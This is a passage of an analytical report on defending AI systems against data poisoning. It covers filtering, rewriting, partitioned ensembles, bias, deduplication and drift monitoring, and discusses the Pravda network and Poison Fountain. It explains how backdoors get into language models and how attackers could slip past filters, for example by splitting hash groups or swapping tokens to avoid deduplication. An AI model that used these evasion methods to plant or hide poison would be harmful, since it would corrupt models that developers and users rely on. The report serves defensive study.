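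But the team has to run its check on data that includes the poison. The six messages labelled "legitimate" have 0, 1, 2, 9, 9 and 9 links. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is about 4, so 9 links is only one standard deviation above the average. The message with 0 links looks slightly more suspicious because it is farther from the average. With thousands of clean messages, the three with 9 links would stand out again, but an attacker could then choose messages with fewer links.

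According to NIST, sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. One older method trains the model with and without each sample and discards any sample that lowers accuracy. This can catch poison that degrades the model, but it is likely to miss a backdoor, which barely affects accuracy on normal inputs. NIST also cites a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data. For example, if every email in the data that mentions a certain firm is legitimate, the firm may be honest, or someone may have planted the pattern.

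Furukawa and Oprea tested this kind of screening on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. They ran three anomaly detectors, each on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together, and also asked a language model to judge the quality of each example. Five of these ten tests found no poisoned examples.

| Setting | Share of poisoned examples found | Share of flagged examples that were poisoned |
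|---|---|---|
| Best detector (CVDD, answers only) | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| Same detector, questions and answers | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| A second detector (DATE, questions only) | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| Language model as judge | 4.1% | 1.7% |

About 2% of the data was poisoned, so flagging examples at random would have done as well as the language model. Even the best detector would leave about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples in the data. In the same study, 50 poisoned examples were enough to make models leak far more questions, so the attack would probably still succeed after filtering.

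Draganov and colleagues gave their filters a much better chance, using information that real defenders would rarely have. In one test, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and which target it favoured, then asked it to remove suspicious samples. In another, they trained a classifier on poisoned samples from the same attack. The main filters still flagged less than 6% of the poisoned data, about the rate at which the basic versions flagged clean data. The filters themselves were reasonable, since two caught every sample of a standard backdoor that used an odd trigger word.

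The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on what was left and asked it 50 questions about its favourite person, country or other thing. The table shows how often it named the attacker's target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Fully informed language model | Classifier trained on the poison | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
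| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 56% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the average on this model from about 60% to 33%. That is more than a marginal reduction, which is how the researchers describe the effect of their strongest defences. But paraphrasing had no effect when the target was the United Kingdom, and it helped less in most cases on the larger GPT-4.1. A defender who doesn't know the target can't tell which of these results to expect.

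Asking the finished model direct questions worked better when the hidden preference was an ordinary one. An AI judge flagged something as "off" in every test of such a model, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting a model's internal workings as well as its data and answers.

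Sanitisation also includes sampling, which may be underrated against attacks that need a fixed number of documents. If a developer trains on a random third of the available documents, about 83 of an attacker's 250 poisoned documents remain, fewer than the 100 that failed in the pretraining experiments. But the developer loses two-thirds of the data, and an attacker who expects this can plant 750 documents.

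Filters are still useful because they catch clumsy attacks and accidental errors with little effort. But a filter finding nothing is weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

### Rewriting the data before training

A defender can also change every record without identifying the poisoned ones. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite each fine-tuning example before training. They guided each rewrite with similar examples retrieved from a collection assumed to be harmless. A rewritten example is less likely to keep an odd trigger phrase or the harmful answer that went with it.

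The study tested five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often, on average, prompts with a trigger still produced a harmful answer.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples as a guide | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% |
| CleanGen, which checks the model's output as it writes | 49.0% |
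| CROW, which changes the training procedure | 68.6% |

In the researchers' timing test, guided rewriting raised the total running time by 38.5%, from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes. CleanGen took 33.67 minutes. Models they fine-tuned on a rewritten version of a clean dataset did no worse on average across seven standard benchmarks.

Guided rewriting also helped when the poison had no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, which made the models more likely to answer harmful requests of all kinds. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.1% of such requests before the attack and 72.0% afterwards. With rewriting, it complied with 33.4%, still about 16 times the original rate.

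A backdoor that works 30.7% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, at least one in three tries would succeed about 67% of the time. Halloran and Bhatt also didn't test their method on Phantom Transfer, and the mixed results for paraphrasing suggest that it might fail there. The earlier test on web comments also suggests this, since rewriting removed most trigger phrases but left most of the fluent false claims.

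Rewriting has drawbacks that benchmarks don't measure. The contractor's 5,000 documents contain torque settings and part numbers, and a model that rewrites all of them may change a few. Under NSA's rules, each rewritten record is also a new version that the contractor has to store, sign and link to the original. The rewriting model also needs vetting, because it processes every record. The researchers used a community-modified open model, which would need the kind of assurances that NSA wants from model suppliers.

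### How many poisoned records an ensemble can tolerate

An ensemble is a group of models that vote on each answer. NSA recommends ensembles because malicious data "may only affect a subset" of the models. But if all the models train on the same poisoned data, they can all learn the same error.

The models need separate data, so Deep Partition Aggregation, which NIST describes, splits the training data into parts that don't overlap and trains one model on each. The X-ray company's earlier plan to split its scans into ten groups, so that it could delete a scan without retraining everything, would also give it this protection.

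To see how much protection, suppose the company hashes each record and uses the hash to assign it to one of 101 groups. A record that an attacker adds goes into one group and reaches one model, so p added records can change at most p votes. In the worst case, each changed vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the leader still wins as long as

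a − p > b + p

which means

p < (a − b) / 2

Suppose 70 models vote "healthy", 20 vote "pneumonia" and 11 give other answers. Half the gap is 25, so the result is safe against 24 added records, which could at worst make the vote 46 to 44. A 25th record could produce a tie. If the attacker alters existing records, the limit is 12, because altering a record changes its hash, which may move it from one group to another and affect two models.

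The same argument applies if the company's data is already poisoned when it counts these votes. If the vote is 70 to 20 and the attacker has added at most 24 records, models trained without those records would have given the same answer. This assumes that training on the same data always produces the same model, so the company has to fix every random choice in its training program.

A limit of 24 is well short of 250 poisoned documents. Even a unanimous vote of 101 models is safe against only 50 added records. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 requires a gap of more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models if they all agree, or 1,011 if they split in the same proportions as 70 to 20. With 1,011 models, each would learn from about ten of the company's 10,000 scans.

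The guarantee is very cautious, though, because it assumes that one poisoned record is enough to take over a model. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over 101 groups, each model sees two or three of them, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 didn't plant a backdoor. If each model needs about 250, an attacker would have to add some 25,000 documents to reach that number in every group. An attacker who knows how the hash assigns records would need only about 6,250, adjusting each one until it lands in one of 25 chosen groups. The company can prevent this by using a keyed hash and keeping the key secret.

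Training 101 models, each on 1/101 of the data, takes about as much computation as training one model of the same size on all of it. But each of the 101 models is less accurate, and the company has to run all of them for every scan.

For a large language model, this loss is severe. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 101 models gives each about 2.6 billion, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with only 130 million parameters. Giving each of 101 models with 13 billion parameters its own 260 billion tokens would take about 26 trillion tokens and 101 times the computing power needed to train one. Voting is also awkward for written answers because two models rarely produce the same paragraph. The models could vote on one token at a time, but every model would have to run for every token.

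Differential privacy offers a similar guarantee without separate models, and NIST lists it as a possible defence against targeted poisoning. But the guarantee weakens with every record the attacker adds, as it did with VaultGemma's repeated documents. At an ε of 2 per record, the bound for 250 records is a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

Ensembles make most sense for a classifier with plenty of data, few possible answers and untrusted contributors who can each add only a few records. The contractor's case is harder. It could divide its 5,000 documents among 101 copies of a foundation model, about 50 each, and the vote would limit the effect of a few poisoned documents. But all 101 copies start from the same parameters, so if the foundation model already has a backdoor, every copy may inherit it and they could all vote for the same wrong answer.

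## False, biased and duplicated data, and telling error from attack

NSA and its partners also list statistical bias, duplicate records and missing metadata under the heading "maliciously modified data", though these usually result from carelessness or bad luck. They partly acknowledge that the heading doesn't fit by noting that "unintentional data errors and duplications" carry risks too.

### One heading for errors and attacks

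The main argument for putting error and attack under a single heading is that they can do the same damage. If an employee had labelled three spam messages with 9 links each as "legitimate" by mistake, the spam filter's threshold would have risen to 5.5 links, just as it did under attack. Many remedies are also the same. For example, an auditor can trace a wrong label through a ledger and correct it without knowing why it was wrong.

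But a fix that prevents an accidental error may not stop an attacker, who can adapt to it. Suppose the team starts rejecting any "legitimate" message with 9 or more links. That stops a repeat of the employee's mistake, but an attacker who learns of the rule can send three messages with 8 links each. The legitimate average is then 4.5 and the threshold 5.25, so spam with 5 links still gets through.

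An attacker also chooses where the errors go, which can make a routine quality check misleading. Suppose 100 of the X-ray company's 10,000 scans have the wrong label. A reviewer who checks 300 scans at random will find about three wrong labels, whatever the cause. If careless annotators made the mistakes, the error rate is probably about 1% for most kinds of patient. An attacker could put all 100 wrong labels on the 120 scans that show a pacemaker, making five out of six of those labels wrong.

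In the March 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners distinguish error from attack and do not match low-quality data to any category of attack. They still recommend some of the same tools for both, such as filtering out both noise and poisoned content.

That arrangement seems better because errors and attacks need different follow-up. The company can respond to an honest mistake by correcting the labels and retraining its annotators. After an attack, it also has to find out how the attacker got in and look for other changes that seem normal. Bad records that return in a new form after a fix may be the most useful clue to an attack, because they suggest that somebody is responding to the fix.

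### Statistical bias

The agencies define bias as an effect that makes a result unrepresentative by "systematically distorting it". Random error may distort any one result, but it averages out. Suppose the X-ray company wants to know how common pneumonia is among a hospital's patients:

| | Patients a year | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency ward | 4,000 | 1,200 (30%) |
| Outpatient clinic | 16,000 | 800 (5%) |
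| Whole hospital | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) |

A random sample of 100 patients from the whole hospital would typically miss the true 10% by about three percentage points. A sample of 2,000 from the emergency ward alone would have a random error of only about one point, but its estimate would be close to 30%, and collecting more emergency scans would not bring that estimate closer to 10%.

A model trained on those scans inherits the distortion. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 60% of scans with pneumonia and 20% of those without. The chance that a patient with the shadow has pneumonia is

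Emergency ward: (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 56%

Outpatient clinic: (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 14%

If the shadow is the only evidence the model has, it learns to predict "pneumonia" whenever a scan shows one. In the outpatient clinic, that prediction would be wrong about six times out of seven. But every training scan is genuine and correctly labelled, so its hash and signature would pass any check. A saboteur could get the same result by withholding the outpatient scans, without falsifying anything.

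The agencies want training data to represent "the totality of the information relevant to any given topic", which no dataset can do. A more realistic goal is to compare the sample with the population and correct the proportions. If the company also collects some outpatient scans, it can weight the two groups by their shares of the population, which gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

This advice is in tension with the first of the ten controls, which tells organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible. A well-run emergency ward is an authoritative source, but its scans are unrepresentative. To fix the bias, the company may have to accept scans from small clinics with poorer records.

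The agencies also ask for training and evaluation sets that don't overlap. That prevents a model from being tested on scans it has memorised, but if both sets come from the emergency ward, the test won't reveal the bias.

*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026) points out that bias can be essential to a desired result. For example, the company might include extra scans of a rare disease so that the model has enough examples to learn from.

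### "Ideological bias" in the executive orders

In the same paragraph, the agencies write that Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025, "mandates" that government entities develop AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That overstates the order. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the order is titled, uses the phrase only in its opening statement of purpose and doesn't define it. It then directs officials to write an action plan and review policies made under a revoked 2023 order.

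Two months after the guidance, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) required agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add these principles to their procurement policies. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, whose owners are among the guidance's main readers, but Vought encourages those owners to comply where practicable.

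This policy meaning of bias differs from the statistical one, which is a gap between a result and a measurable reference, such as the hospital's true rate of 10%. No such reference exists for whether taxes are too high. Reducing one kind of bias can increase the other. If 70% of a representative sample of articles favours one side of a tax debate, a model that reproduces this split matches its sources but is arguably partisan. Adjusting the split to 50% would make the model more neutral but less representative.

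The guidance takes its statistical definition of bias from NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). It leaves out their next sentence, where they warn that the statistical view doesn't cover all the risks of bias. They also count institutional practices and human judgement as significant sources of bias. The July 2025 order, by contrast, treats concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of an ideology that distorts AI. A company checking whether its scans leave out outpatients needs only the statistical meaning, so it can ignore this dispute.

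### Finding exact and near-duplicates

Websites often copy each other's news stories, templates and quotations. NSA warns that unintended duplicates can cause overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

A developer can easily remove exact copies by hashing every document and keeping one for each hash. This step removed about 17% of the documents collected for an open language model, according to *K2-V2* (2025).

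Changing one comma produces a different hash, so finding near-duplicates requires another method. A common one compares the short sequences of words in two texts. "The pump needs new oil every six months" contains six three-word sequences. Changing "six" to "nine" alters two of them and leaves four intact. Together the two sentences contain eight different sequences and share four, so their similarity J is 4/8, or 0.5.

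A billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, too many to compare one by one. A method called MinHash gets around this by hashing every sequence in a document and keeping only the smallest value. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value is equal to J. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a dataset in more than 1,000 languages, repeats this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one group. The probability of that is

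1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

This gives about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 56% at 0.7 and 92% at 0.8.

The method doesn't identify which version is correct. Changing one number on a 500-word page leaves the similarity at about 0.98 when the pages are compared by five-word sequences, so the software will almost certainly treat them as duplicates and delete one. If someone has copied a pump manual and altered the oil-change interval, the software may keep the altered page. Keeping the copy with the best provenance would reduce this risk.

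Most developers look for duplicates by comparing whole documents, as *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes, so they miss passages repeated inside otherwise different pages.

### What repetition does to a model

A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted texts up to 256 times in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the dataset. A model is therefore more likely to memorise a password that appears once in 100 billion tokens than one that appears once in 500 billion. Extra clean data seems to reduce memorisation,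 although it didn't stop the backdoors planted with 250 documents.

Near-duplicates are almost as harmful as exact ones. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model on books containing ten versions of a 100-token passage. They then measured how well a membership inference attack could recognise the original passage, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

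| What the book contained | Attack's score (AUC) |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced in each | 0.68 |

Some developers delete any exact repeat of 50 tokens or more. Making four evenly spaced replacements in the passage evaded that rule with little loss of memorisation. The researchers wanted to help authors plant hidden passages that would reveal whether a company had trained on their books, but a poisoner could use the same method to disguise deliberate repeats, whereas text repeated by accident, such as a website template, is not altered to evade a filter.

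Duplicates also waste computing power. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of each training run to repeated documents and varied only how many documents they repeated and how often. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst when about 4.5 million tokens were repeated roughly 155 times. In that case, it did only as well as a model trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computing power.

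The study suggests that repetition leads a model to memorise the repeated data at the expense of general learning. Repeating a large set a few times or a tiny one thousands of times generally did less harm than cases in between. In larger models, the harm peaked at fewer repeats. Commercial models are far bigger than any in the study, so the exact numbers won't apply to them.

Removing copied text may not be enough for the most capable models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models improve, texts with the same meaning but different wording increasingly affect training the way copied text does.

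### Copies as a sign of trust

FineWeb2 kept one document from each group of near-duplicates and recorded the group's size. Without that record, deduplication would have lost the count needed for NSA's consensus approach.

Their results give little reason to treat a high number of copies as a sign of quality. They roughly measured poor quality by the share of documents that their other filters rejected. In most of the languages they checked, the filters rejected a larger share than average of both the pages with no copies and the most-copied pages. A developer who accepted only widely copied pages would therefore include a lot of poor material.

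The developers used the counts to repeat documents from the better groups up to ten times, which generally improved the models. Repeating documents could also help an attacker. If 25 poisoned documents passed the filters and each had a number of copies that put it in a group repeated ten times, they would appear 250 times in the training data. A model may learn less from repeats of 25 documents than from 250 different ones, but a developer should still check a document's source before repeating it.

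### Filtering for truth

The agencies treat deliberately inserting false or misleading information, sometimes called disinformation, as a form of data poisoning. They recommend removing such information "to the extent feasible" by fact-checking, comparing sources and tracking provenance.

Filtering out false claims is very hard at web scale. Suppose a billion documents contain ten factual claims each, and 1% of the claims are false. An automated checker that is right 95% of the time would catch 95 million of the 100 million false claims. It would also wrongly reject 495 million true ones, so about five in six rejected claims would be true. Deleting whole documents would be worse, because an article that debunks a rumour usually has to repeat it.

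Developers can filter data by source instead of checking each claim. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions and known sources of disinformation. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because most of it comes from Russia, where the law restricts what people can publish. Filtering by source takes far less work, but it discards true statements from blocked sites and misses false ones that honest sites have copied.

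A model's national origin is a poor guide to how well it resists false claims. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian. When tested in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. The make-up of the training data, the languages it covered and the form of the question mattered more than origin.

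### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison AI with disinformation is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This small readership is one reason researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". A network this size could also easily pass a test that accepts whatever appears on many websites.

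In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots in Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions per chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of the 21 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

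The network's sites appeared as sources in 34 answers, but only four used them to support a false claim. All 34 answered narrow questions that closely matched stories on the sites, and none answered questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that the cause is probably "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot uses whatever it finds.

That is good evidence against a broad influence on chatbots, but it doesn't rule out grooming. A sensible propagandist would target those gaps. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing so, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose. They also asked only 13 questions, all in English and on a single day.

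Neither test shows that the network changed a model's parameters, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. A chatbot can repeat a false article from that search even if its training data was clean. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data".

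The same confusion affects a test from 2026. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who posted an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Developers rarely train and release a new model that fast, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a search. The difference matters because blocking a website stops a chatbot from retrieving it but doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

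### Declared attempts to poison AI

Some people openly say they want to poison training data. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began offering links to faulty code, which website owners could hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to "inflict damage" on it, Futurism reported. They promise a practically endless supply of this code, and if every sample is different, a developer can't remove them all by matching hashes.

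Some artists have a more defensive aim and use Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters images so that AI systems learn less from them, according to TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. The same article notes that companies filter and review data before training, which makes all such efforts harder. Futurism's report left open how many website owners would join Poison Fountain and whether companies could easily filter out its code.

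### Whether anyone has confirmed an attack

To confirm that someone poisoned a model, investigators would need to show that a person altered the data deliberately, that the data entered a training set, and that it changed the model. The recent cases fall short of this:

| Case | Deliberate? | In training data? | Changed a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probably | Probably, in some web crawls | Not shown |
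| Poison Fountain | Yes, openly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hot dog article | Yes, as a test | Very unlikely within a day | Not shown |

There are older cases, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, but those systems kept learning directly from their users. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets in 2022 and found no malicious changes.

The March 2026 guidance makes the much stronger claim that joint reporting has "confirmed" poisoning by adversaries. But the only link on its page leads to the May 2025 guidance, in which NSA and its partners called poisoning a viable threat but documented no incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that other research from 2025 found several organisations had been victims of poisoning, but it doesn't name the research, so readers can't check what those organisations counted as poisoning.

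Real attacks may have gone unreported, because well-made poisoned data is hard to detect and developers disclose so little about their data that outsiders can rarely investigate. But a contractor asking its board for money to defend against poisoning would do better to cite the experiments showing that poisoning can work than to say that the agencies have confirmed attacks.

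## Data drift and attacks on a running system

A model trained on clean data can still start to fail in use, because the world changes while the model's parameters stay the same. NSA and its partners call this data drift and describe it as natural and expected. They also want operators to distinguish it from poisoning, and suggest as a rule of thumb that a gradual change is more likely to be drift and an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack.

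### Three things that can change

If X is an input and Y is the correct answer, the probability of seeing them together is

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes the mix of inputs, and P(Y | X) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. P(Y) is how common each answer is overall. All three can change for the X-ray company:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| P(X), the inputs | The hospital starts to treat more young patients |
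| P(Y), the outcomes | A bad winter doubles the share of patients with pneumonia |
| P(Y \| X), the relation between them | New diagnostic criteria turn some "healthy" scans into "pneumonia" |

These changes often occur together. When pneumonia becomes more common, more scans show shadows, and any given shadow is more likely to be pneumonia, as in the earlier comparison of the emergency ward with the outpatient clinic.

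Software can detect a change in P(X) without knowing the correct answers, but it usually needs them to detect a change in P(Y | X) (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026). Suppose a company receives 1,000 messages a week, and 400 of them have enough links for its spam filter to block them. Last year, 360 of those 400 were spam. This year, suppliers send more newsletters and spammers send less, so only 200 of the 400 are spam. The link counts have not changed, so a monitor that checks only inputs would not detect the change. Yet the filter now blocks 200 legitimate messages a week instead of 40. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes this kind of change in network security as harder to observe and more damaging than a change in the inputs alone.

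The agencies define data drift as a change in the statistical properties of "the input data to an operational AI system", which covers only P(X). Their own three examples go further:

| Example in the guidance | What mainly changes | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A data source switches from miles to kilometres | P(X): every recorded distance becomes 1.6 times larger | Yes |
| A new type of malware appears | P(X), and P(Y) if malware also becomes more common | The new files, but not the change in how common malware is |
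| Two companies merge | P(Y \| X): access that used to suggest an intruder now comes from a new colleague | No |

The merger also brings some new inputs, so an input monitor might well raise an alarm. But it couldn't detect that a login from the other company's office now means something different. The agencies describe this example as a change in how inputs and outputs are related, which their definition leaves out. Their advice is broader than the definition, because they also want operators to monitor outputs and accuracy.

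### Measuring drift with the population stability index

Banks have long had to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit model. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define as

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

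The analyst first divides the values into groups, or bins. Here qⱼ is the share of the original data in bin j, and pⱼ is the share of the new data in that bin. Suppose the X-ray company compares the ages of this month's patients with those in its training data:

| Age | Training data (q) | This month (p) | (p − q) · ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| 40 to 64 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
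| 65 and over | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

Bins that grow and bins that shrink both add to the PSI, so the changes can't cancel out. A PSI of zero means that each bin's share is identical in the two datasets.

Whether 0.241 is a large change depends on the convention. By a banking rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues quote, values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate a small change, and only higher values a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a significant change at 0.2, which 0.241 exceeds.

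Neither rule accounts for the number of patients. If the company had seen only 25 patients this month, chance alone would produce a PSI of 0.24 or more about one time in 20. With 10,000 patients, even a PSI of 0.0006 would be unusual. The PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one dataset but not in the other.

Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness, because in large samples they react to trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose share of men has risen from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, normally strong evidence of change, but hardly any bank would rebuild a model because of it. They suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the X-ray company, the overlap is 20% + 30% + 30%, or 80%, which is easier to explain to a hospital manager than a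 PSI of 0.241.

None of these measures identifies the cause of a change. Suppose a credit model treats people with several recent credit enquiries as risky, and a new lender checks the whole population for a marketing campaign. Everyone then has one more enquiry on record, so many people look riskier even though their ability to repay hasn't changed.

### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

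An X-ray image has too many pixels to sort into a few bins, so researchers have to compress images before comparing datasets. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of doing this. The guidance cites the study when it recommends analysing the inputs to healthcare AI systems directly, as well as monitoring the systems' performance.

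The researchers used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A model checked each image for 14 findings. For the drift detector, the researchers used a program to reduce each image to 512 numbers and added the model's 14 predictions. They compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one. To judge whether a difference was real, they repeatedly shuffled the two groups together and checked how often a random split produced a difference as large.

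When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the model's average score for recognising the findings (its AUC) barely changed. The drift detector detected the change in the data after a delay. The steady score is less reassuring than it looks, because COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings and because the correct answers came from a program that read radiologists' reports, and drift can affect that program too.

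Kore and colleagues then artificially changed the mix of patients, using 4,000 older and 4,000 newer images. Their most sensitive detector picked up the change when 5% of the newer images came from an added group of patients aged 18 to 35. When the added patients were 65 or over, the share had to reach 30%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and they warn that a detector could work less well for some groups of patients than for others.

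The detector's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, it flagged an added group of men once the men made up 40% of the newer set, but with 500 images it never did. A clinic that takes 20 chest X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect 4,000, and by then the warning might be of little use.

A study by Kore and colleagues partly conflicts with the guidance that cites it. The agencies write that drift ordinarily begins as small losses in performance, but the researchers found clear drift with no visible loss in the average score. Averages can hide such losses, though. When the researchers changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings varied more.

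### Whether an alarm means harm

Later research has found that drift does not always harm a model. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicted deaths in hospital within two weeks, using records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. It also detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases then fell by 0.12. But it detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third test.

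Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, distinguished more directly between changes that set off alarms and changes that cause harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them, and ran two kinds of monitor on two existing models. One kind tracked the model's internal representation (the numbers it computes just before its predictions), and the other tracked the predictions.

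| Change | Internal monitor raised an alarm | Prediction monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 altered versions of the images, two models | 97% | 52% |
| Six internal changes designed to leave every prediction the same | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The alarms in the second row were correct because the internal numbers had changed, but no patient would have received a different result. Changes in the predictions were the best guide to how much less accurate the model's probabilities had become, but the internal monitor was a better guide to losses in AUC. Both models were fairly weak on these images, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the main result held when Badea and colleagues repeated the test with two stronger models.

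Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, inserting changes at known points. Gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones. A detector that used only the inputs ranked first when the researchers abruptly scrambled the input features, but close to last when they changed the correct labels but not the inputs.

An operator therefore needs enough recent cases with verified answers to detect a fall in accuracy, as well as an automatic monitor. If a model is right 90% of the time, a sample of 100 checked cases measures its accuracy to within about six percentage points, so a fall to 85% could easily go unnoticed. A sample of 1,000 narrows the margin to about two points.

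### Testing the rule about gradual and abrupt change

The agencies' rule fails in both directions:

| Case | How fast the data changes | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A data source switches from miles to kilometres | At once | Innocent |
| A hospital buys X-ray machines from another manufacturer | At once | Innocent |
| A pandemic changes who comes to hospital | Within weeks | Innocent |
| Someone adds a few poisoned records every week | Over months | Attack |
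| A backdoor waits for its trigger | No visible change | Attack |

The switch to kilometres is the agencies' own example of drift. The new X-ray machines are also a realistic cause. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, researchers gave a model images from a different equipment manufacturer, and their drift test detected the change (p < 0.001). *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, identifies new treatment guidelines and replaced laboratory hardware as other causes of failed predictions.

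Some of the confusion comes from terminology. Subasri and colleagues use "data drift" only for gradual changes and "data shift" for changes in general. Under that definition, a sudden change can't be drift, but it may still have a cause other than an attack.

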